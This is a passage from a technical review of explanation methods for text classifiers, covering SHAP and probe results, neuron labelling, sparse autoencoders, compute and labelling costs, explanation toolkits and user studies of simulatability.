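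They conclude that agreement between attribution methods is no substitute for an intervention. That is right, but their results aren't a clean test of SHAP, because the SHAP scores explain the probes while the intervention effects were measured in GPT-2. SHAP's values are exact for the linear probe, so a poor match with the effects in GPT-2 can't mean that SHAP described the probe wrongly. The probe may rely on features that GPT-2 barely uses to predict the next word.

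The near-zero direction results for the linear probe have a simpler explanation. The score of feature j there is

wⱼ · (average activation on the test sentences − average activation on the background sentences)

and both sets are random samples of the same reviews. Suppose a feature has a weight of +2, with an average activation of 0.28 on the test sentences and 0.30 on the background. Its score is 2 × (−0.02) = −0.04, although increasing the feature raises the probe's score for positive sentiment. The sign depends on which sentences happened to be in each sample. The probe weight has no such problem, which probably explains why it predicted direction best.

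Scores for individual sentences avoid this averaging. Among the features active in a sentence, the linear probe's SHAP scores for that sentence had a direction correlation of 0.14 with the effects of ablation, compared with −0.31 for the averaged scores. Anyone who uses SHAP to decide whether a feature pushes a text towards a label should use the scores for that text.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also made edits with a known effect on sentiment, either deleting a sentence's only sentiment word or adding a clause such as "it was wonderful." They checked whether SHAP ranked the changed features above randomly chosen ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. SHAP scored 0.79 for insertions but only 0.52 for deletions. GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions, so an unresponsive output doesn't fully explain the low score.

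They suggest that deleting a word spreads small changes over many features. The word's position may also matter. The added word always comes just before the final full stop, where they read the activations, but a deleted word can come from anywhere in the sentence. Deleting a word from the end, or adding one at the beginning, would help separate the two explanations.

### Testing an ordinary fine-tuned classifier

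None of these studies changed units in a network fine-tuned to classify text. Blicharz and Grunwald caution against comparing their results directly with those from fine-tuned detectors. Fine-tuning could concentrate the useful information in fewer neurons or leave it as redundant as before, and they can't tell which from their frozen network. The other studies looked at word prediction, where the output is one of thousands of tokens rather than one of a few categories. The closest evidence comes from Le Bail and colleagues, who often flipped labels by removing concepts from fine-tuned models, though they removed combinations of neurons from rebuilt activations.

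A fine-tuned classifier removes one source of doubt because its own output layer replaces the separate probe. If that layer is linear, as in the 64-neuron news classifier, researchers can find the exact effect of changing a last-layer activation by recalculating the scores from saved activations. For neurons in earlier layers, they have to run the rest of the network after every change.

The Iraq neurons would be a good test case. A researcher could take World stories set in Baghdad, rewrite them to take place in Lima, and copy the seven activations from each rewritten story into the original. If the neurons respond to World stories in general, their activations should hardly differ between the two versions, and copying them should have little effect. If they respond to Iraq and the classifier relies on that, the probability of World should fall. The researcher should report the change in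 probability as well as the share of flipped labels, since seven redundant neurons may shift every story's probability a little without flipping any labels. Paraphrases that keep the story in Baghdad would show how much the activations change with the wording alone.

The choice of which neurons to change together matters because there are too many groups to test. Sajjad and colleagues note that finding the neurons that work together would require ablating every possible combination, and that the shortcuts people use can miss some of these neurons. Even a layer of 64 neurons has more than 621 million groups of seven. Labels from neuron-concept analysis can shorten the search by suggesting which neurons to change together, even when the labels are too imprecise to explain a prediction.

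## How much does each method cover, and what does it cost?

Each method explains only part of what a classifier does, and the methods differ in which part they explain and how much computing, labelling and reading they require. Testing every group of neurons in a layer would take far too long, as would reading an attribution for every article a busy news classifier handles.

### Four kinds of coverage

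Coverage can mean the share of inputs a method explains, the range of concepts it can find, the share of internal units it labels, or the share of a decision it accounts for. A method can have high coverage in one sense and none in another.

| Method | Inputs explained | Concepts it can find | Internal units labelled | Share of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | one text per explanation | words and phrases in that text | none | with complete methods, the whole difference from a baseline |
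| Counterfactual edits | texts that somebody can edit sensibly | those named in advance | none | the effect of one change at a time |
| Probes | any text | those named and labelled in advance | none; each concept gets a direction | none |
| Neuron-concept analysis | texts that strongly activate a labelled neuron | those on a list, or those a language model can describe | some or all neurons in a layer | easy to calculate only in a linear last layer |
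| Factorisation and SAEs | any text | those that recur in the activations | new features, not neurons | measurable by running the classifier on rebuilt activations |

The entry for neurons in the second column may look broader than it is, because Das and colleagues took their labels only from articles that activated each neuron close to its maximum. If an article activates every neuron at about half its maximum, those activations still determine its category, but the labels don't explain them.

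Attribution returns words, so if a classifier relies on a writer's tone, the reader has to infer this from the highlighted words. Probes can test for tone directly, but Feldhus and Kopf point out that methods with a fixed set of concepts may miss whatever else the network has learned. Factorisation and SAEs don't need a list of concepts in advance, but some of what they return isn't a recognisable concept. Sun and colleagues applied two such methods to a news classifier and extracted 20 concepts with each. By their count, 13 of COCKATIEL's concepts and 7 of ConceptSHAP's had a clear meaning.

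The share of units labelled depends on how good a label has to be. Das and colleagues labelled 53 of the 64 neurons in their layer (83%), but only 25 of the 64 (39%) had labels that passed both rounds of tests. In GPT-2 XL, every neuron got a description, but only about 0.3% of the descriptions scored at least 0.8 in simulation. Anyone reporting coverage should count only the labels that passed a test, and name the test.

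Unlike complete attributions, effects measured by editing aren't shares of a decision that add up to the whole. In the restaurant reviews of Abraham and colleagues, the average effects of the four aspects on BERT's rating add up to 5.34 stars, although a rating can rise by at most 4.

In a linear last layer, the neurons' contributions to the choice between Business and World can be added together, but some can be negative. If labelled neurons contribute +3 for one article and unlabelled ones +1, the labels cover 75% of the total. If the unlabelled neurons contribute −1 instead, the same calculation gives 3/2, or 150%, which makes no sense as a share. It is better to report the two sums separately.

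### Why many local explanations don't add up to a global one

Since an attribution explains one text, it is tempting to explain thousands of texts and average the scores. The "not good" classifier shows what goes wrong. By occlusion, "good" scores +0.4 in the one-word review "good" and −0.3 in "not good". If a share p of the reviews containing "good" are of the first kind and the rest are of the second, the average score is

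0.4p − 0.3(1 − p) = 0.7p − 0.3

The average is +0.33 when p is 0.9. When p is 3/7, the average is zero and "good" appears not to matter. The classifier is the same in both cases, so the average partly reflects the dataset. Averaging the absolute values of the scores would show that "good" matters, but not that "not" reverses its effect. Finding that rule requires comparing the texts where the score is positive with those where it is negative.

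A sample of explanations can also miss rare behaviour. Suppose one article in a thousand contains a tag that decides its category. If a developer explains 500 random articles, the chance that none of them contains the tag is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. Neuron-concept analysis is somewhat more likely to find the tag, because it ranks all the available articles by activation and the developer examines the top of the list. The tagged articles will appear there if a neuron responds strongly to the tag, but not if the tag only adds a little to the activation of a neuron that mostly responds to something else.

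A concept is also harder to find when many different words can express it. If a classifier relies on mentions of a court, "judge" might score high in one story, "appeal" in another and "verdict" in a third. No single word has a high total, and a person has to notice that the words belong together.

### Counting model runs

Chan and colleagues count the cost of faithfulness metrics in runs of the classifier, or forward passes, and the same unit works for explanations. For 10,000 texts, the counts are:

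| Method | Runs per text | Runs for 10,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 10,000 of each |
| Occlusion, 48 tokens | 49 forward | 490,000 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward, 50 backward | 500,000 of each |
| LIME, 1,000 altered copies | 1,000 forward | 10 million |
| Exact Shapley values, 20 words | 1,048,576 forward | about 10.5 billion |

The 48 tokens are roughly the average length of an AG News story. The last row is 2²⁰, the number of subsets of 20 words. Exact values for a 48-word story would need about 280 trillion runs.

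Labelling a layer requires a single set of runs, rather than new runs for each article. Das and colleagues ran 7,600 test articles through their classifier and tested their labels on 40 generated sentences for each of 53 neurons. That makes 7,600 + 2,120 = 9,720 runs, slightly fewer than LIME needs for ten articles. When a new article arrives, the classifier computes its activations anyway, and looking up the labels of the active neurons takes no extra runs.

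The comparison is too favorable to neuron labels, because those 9,720 runs don't explain any individual prediction. To explain one, a developer also needs the neurons' effects on the output. In a linear last layer, these take almost no computation. In an earlier layer, ablating each of BERT's 768 neurons separately would take 768 partial runs per article, close to what LIME needs. Ablating every pair would take 294,528.

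Edits need few runs, one for the original text and one for each edited version, and most of the work is writing the edits. A probe needs one run per labelled text to collect activations. Training a logistic regression on the saved activations is usually quick on an ordinary computer.

### Shapley values that change between runs

The number of altered copies can't be chosen freely. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (2023), Yang, Yin and colleagues used KernelSHAP to explain a BERT classifier's predictions for 500 restaurant reviews. They repeated the calculation with five random seeds, which changed only the selection of altered copies. They also averaged each word's effect over 25 random orders. The last column of the table is calculated from their time per review on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

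| Estimator | Rank correlation between runs | Top-five tokens shared | Seconds per review | Hours for 10,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 copies | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.47 | 10 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 copies | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33.40 | 93 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 copies | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123.29 | 342 |
| 25 random orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 183.72 | 510 |

With 200 copies, two runs on the same review agreed on only about one of the five most important tokens, which a user who saw one run could not know. Yang and colleagues treat a correlation above 0.40 as acceptable and say that reaching it takes roughly 33 seconds per review, though on these reviews 2,000 copies fell slightly short. Each of the 25 orders needs one run per token, so a 200-token review takes 5,000 runs.

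Longer texts gave less stable rankings, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that a single word or short phrase can decide a label, so the estimate depends heavily on which copies contain it. They also found that a small average difference between two sets of scores didn't guarantee similar rankings. With 25 copies, the average squared difference rounded to zero, but the rank correlation was only 0.04.

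Scoring sentences instead of tokens is a remedy that takes little compute. A review with ten sentences has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, so calculating exact Shapley values takes about as long as running KernelSHAP with 1,000 copies, and the result doesn't depend on a random seed. However, the scores don't show which words mattered within a sentence, so they would explain very little about AG News items, which are often just a headline and a sentence or two.

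### Explainers that predict Shapley values

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to train a second network to predict the scores. They first calculate reference scores for a set of training texts with the 25-order method. They then train a BERT-based network to output one score per token, minimizing the squared difference from the reference scores. This explainer runs once on each new text, without querying the classifier, and always gives the same scores for the same text. It takes under 50 milliseconds, which they describe as 60 times faster than KernelSHAP with 200 copies.

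They report high accuracy with as few as 5,000 training texts, but computing reference scores for that many texts as long as the reviews in the table would take 5,000 × 183.72 seconds, or about 255 hours, on the same processor. A user who would otherwise run KernelSHAP recovers that time after about 7,500 reviews if they would have used 8,000 copies, or about 270,000 reviews if 200 copies would have been enough. The explainer works for only one classifier, so each retrained version of the classifier needs new reference scores.

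A trained explainer can also give stable scores that are not faithful to the classifier. The method works because the same words tend to matter in many texts, as "delicious" does in restaurant reviews. An explainer that has learned this will probably give "delicious" a high score even in an unusual review where the classifier ignored it, and people often want explanations for those unusual reviews. Yang and colleagues partly address this by refining the predicted scores for a particular text with some real queries to the classifier. It seems sensible to predict scores for every text with the trained explainer and use queries to refine the predictions that matter.

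### Paying for labels and descriptions

The main expense of a probe is labelling texts. The restaurant reviews of Abraham and colleagues took 301,780 judgements on the four aspects alone. A smaller project is affordable. If three people each take ten seconds to decide whether a news story mentions money, labelling 2,000 stories takes about 17 hours of work in total. At $10.50 an hour, the rate Sun and colleagues paid their participants, that costs $175 before fees. This covers only one concept, so a list of 100 would cost $17,500. Neuron-concept analysis with a fixed list has the same expense unless a program can mark the concepts, as it can with single words or parts of speech.

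Having a language model describe each neuron avoids that expense, and it has become much cheaper. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) gives the combined cost of five prompting methods per 1,000 neurons. Writing the descriptions cost $2.50 with GPT-3.5-Turbo and $200 with GPT-4, or four cents per GPT-4 description if the five methods cost about the same. Simulating activations from the descriptions and scoring the results cost another $80, which is 32 times the cost of writing the descriptions with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

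*Semantic Regexes* (2025), which describes features in a structured language instead of free text, gives a formula for the cost of one description:

cost = input price × (prompt tokens + tokens from the feature's texts) + output price × description tokens

At the time, GPT-4o-mini cost $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. A description using 1,200 input tokens and 40 output tokens would cost about 0.02 cents, so describing all 64 neurons of the news classifier would cost just over a cent. The paper estimates that describing every feature in a large set of SAE features for GPT-2 would cost $65 in total, or $1,088 with the bigger GPT-4o.

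Repeated testing and revision cost more. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) goes through four rounds of writing test texts, checking the activations, getting criticism from a language model and revising its description. This takes 13 calls and about 17,000 tokens per feature, which is 34 times the cost of a single attempt but still only $0.006 with GPT-4o-mini. With the most capable models, the paper projects less than $0.13 per feature. These prices are low enough that researchers describing a 64-neuron layer have little reason to publish the descriptions untested.

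An SAE has to be trained before its features can be described. Poché and colleagues write that small concept-extraction runs take minutes on a consumer graphics card, while large SAEs can take hours. ClassifSAE took 14 minutes on saved activations, which is at the low end. Neither SAE training nor other concept extraction is possible through an API that hides the model's activations.

### What Interpreto and EvalxNLP offer

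Interpreto, Poché and colleagues' library, covers both attribution and concepts. Its concept module splits a network in two, collects activations, learns concepts from them, labels the concepts and estimates how much each one matters. Users can choose from 15 ways of defining concepts, including several kinds of SAE. The simplest treats each neuron as a concept. The module can label concepts by their top words, by their most activating texts or with a language model. Interpreto also has seven metrics for concepts and two deletion-style tests for attributions. Probes and TCAV-style directions are planned but not yet included.

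Poché and colleagues describe how a developer might use both halves on an emotion classifier. KernelSHAP highlights plausible words, but several predictions are still wrong. The developer then looks at the concepts for each category and sees that "fear" and "sadness" are poorly separated, because two data sources numbered the categories differently. Word scores would be unlikely to reveal this fault, since the highlighted words were reasonable.

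Poché and colleagues say that Interpreto's attributions typically take 10 to 100 forward passes or 5 to 20 gradient calculations, which is a matter of seconds. That may be too few passes for some sampling methods. For KernelSHAP on long reviews, even 200 passes gave rankings that changed almost completely from run to run. Interpreto scores words rather than tokens by default, so it has fewer pieces to score, but it is still worth running a sampling method twice and comparing the results.

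EvalxNLP, the toolkit by Dhaini and colleagues, is narrower. It handles only classification and only attribution, and its strength is in comparing methods on the user's own data. Besides faithfulness and plausibility, it measures complexity, which is a rough estimate of how much a reader has to take in. One of its two complexity measures is entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is token i's share of the total score, ignoring signs. If one token has the whole score, H is 0, and if 16 tokens share it equally, H is 4 bits. Integrated gradients had the best complexity results in the toolkit's case study on film reviews. A low entropy is pleasant for the reader, but an explanation that gives all the credit to one wrong word has the lowest entropy possible.

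Neither library generates counterfactual edits. A developer who wants to compare every family of methods on one classifier has to combine several tools.

### The reader's time

Reading the explanations often takes longer than computing them. Reading 10,000 attributions at 20 seconds each takes about 56 hours, while studying the labels and top articles of 64 neurons at a minute per neuron takes about an hour. The shorter reading time is probably the best practical argument for analysing neurons in a small layer, but a large SAE has too many features to keep this advantage.

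Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, present a tool, SAEfarer, for this problem. Their example is a BERT-sized classifier fine-tuned on AG News, with 768 activations per token, which the SAE rewrites as 6,144 features. Only eight can be active on any one token. At a minute per feature, a reader would need 102 hours to look at them all, so the tool ranks them by their relation to the classifier's mistakes. To investigate Sci/Tech stories that end up in Business, for example, the user can rank the features by

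(texts with the feature active, labelled Business, truly Sci/Tech) / (texts with the feature active)

A feature active on 50 articles, ten of which have this error, scores 20%. The score can be misleading for rare features, because a feature active on only two articles scores 50% if one of them has the error. SAEfarer shows how often each feature is active, so users can check for this.

The ranking also treats weak and strong activations alike, although they can mean different things. One feature activated most strongly on nuclear weapons and more weakly on troops, threats and other signs of international conflict. Another activated most strongly on the Space Shuttle but also activated on "shuttled" in a story unrelated to space. Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge this limit and a more serious one, that the rankings show correlations and not causes.

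Five PhD students who work on interpretability tried the tool in two-hour sessions, including 30 minutes exploring the news classifier. On a standard usability questionnaire, it scored between 70 and 90 out of 100, with an average of 79, which counts as "Good". The students found the rankings helpful but wanted to see whole articles, because a few tokens of context weren't always enough to tell whether the classifier or the dataset's label was wrong. Most also wanted to see every feature active on a given text. Some doubted the quality of the SAE because certain features had no clear meaning or didn't respond as expected to test sentences.

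The pilot produced useful feedback on a prototype, but it didn't measure whether anyone understood the classifier better afterwards. Neither did EvalxNLP's study, in which 20 people rated the software's usability and their satisfaction with it. Their average ratings were above 3 out of 5 on every criterion.

### Do explanations help people predict a classifier?

A more demanding test is whether an explanation lets a person predict the classifier's output, a property called simulatability. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) describes the procedure that Hase and Bansal used in 2020 for classifiers of text and tables. Participants predict the output without an explanation and then with one, and the explanation's score is the gain in accuracy. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same two-phase design to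 test language models' explanations of their own behavior, with both people and language models making the predictions.

Sun and colleagues ran a test of this kind with 24 participants, using 20 AG News articles and 20 beer reviews. The test included COCKATIEL and ConceptSHAP, which explained an existing classifier, and ECO-Concept, the team's own concept-based classifier.

| Explanation | News: correct predictions | Beer: correct predictions |
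|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 80.8% |
| ConceptSHAP | 78.3% | 83.3% |
| COCKATIEL | 83.3% | 96.7% |
| ECO-Concept | 86.7% | 98.3% |

Every method raised accuracy, but the differences between them on news are small. Three people answered each question, so each method's result should come from 60 answers, which would mean 50 correct answers with COCKATIEL and 47 with ConceptSHAP. Participants always did the round without explanations first, so part of the gain may come from seeing the same articles again. With ConceptSHAP, participants became more accurate on news, but their average confidence rating fell from 4.44 to 3.80.

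A bigger problem is that the explanations showed how much each concept contributed to each category. A participant could pick the category with the largest contributions and be right most of the time without learning anything about how the classifier treats other articles. To rule this out, participants would have to study explanations of some articles and then predict the labels of new ones without explanations. Sun and colleagues' results show that people can read these explanations correctly, but are weak evidence that people come to understand the classifier.

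*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) comes closer to such a test by asking for predictions about altered questions, although a language model makes the predictions instead of a person. Among attribution-based explanations, those that named the most important sentence helped the most. When a language model rewrote the top-ranked evidence as fluent prose, the gains were very small. This is a reason to be cautious about the sentences EvalxNLP generates from attribution scores. Dhaini and colleagues added this feature after their user study and plan to evaluate it in another.

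None of these studies gave participants neuron labels, so they don't show whether a label such as "Iraq, Gaza Strip, Baghdad" helps a person predict what a news classifier will do. Testing this would take little effort. Participants could see the labels of the most active neurons for 20 stories, along with each neuron's weight for the four categories, and then predict how the classifier will label 20 new stories without help. A second group could get the same number of LIME explanations, and a third could see only the stories and the classifier's labels.

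Such an experiment could also show how much an explanation's accuracy matters to its readers. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested this by having participants learn to predict an AI's classifications of time series from heatmaps. Depending on the group, the heatmaps overlapped the region that actually decided the classification by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. A researcher could adapt this design to neuron labels by swapping a growing share of them between neurons. If readers did equally well with the swapped labels, their correct predictions would have to come from something other than the labels.
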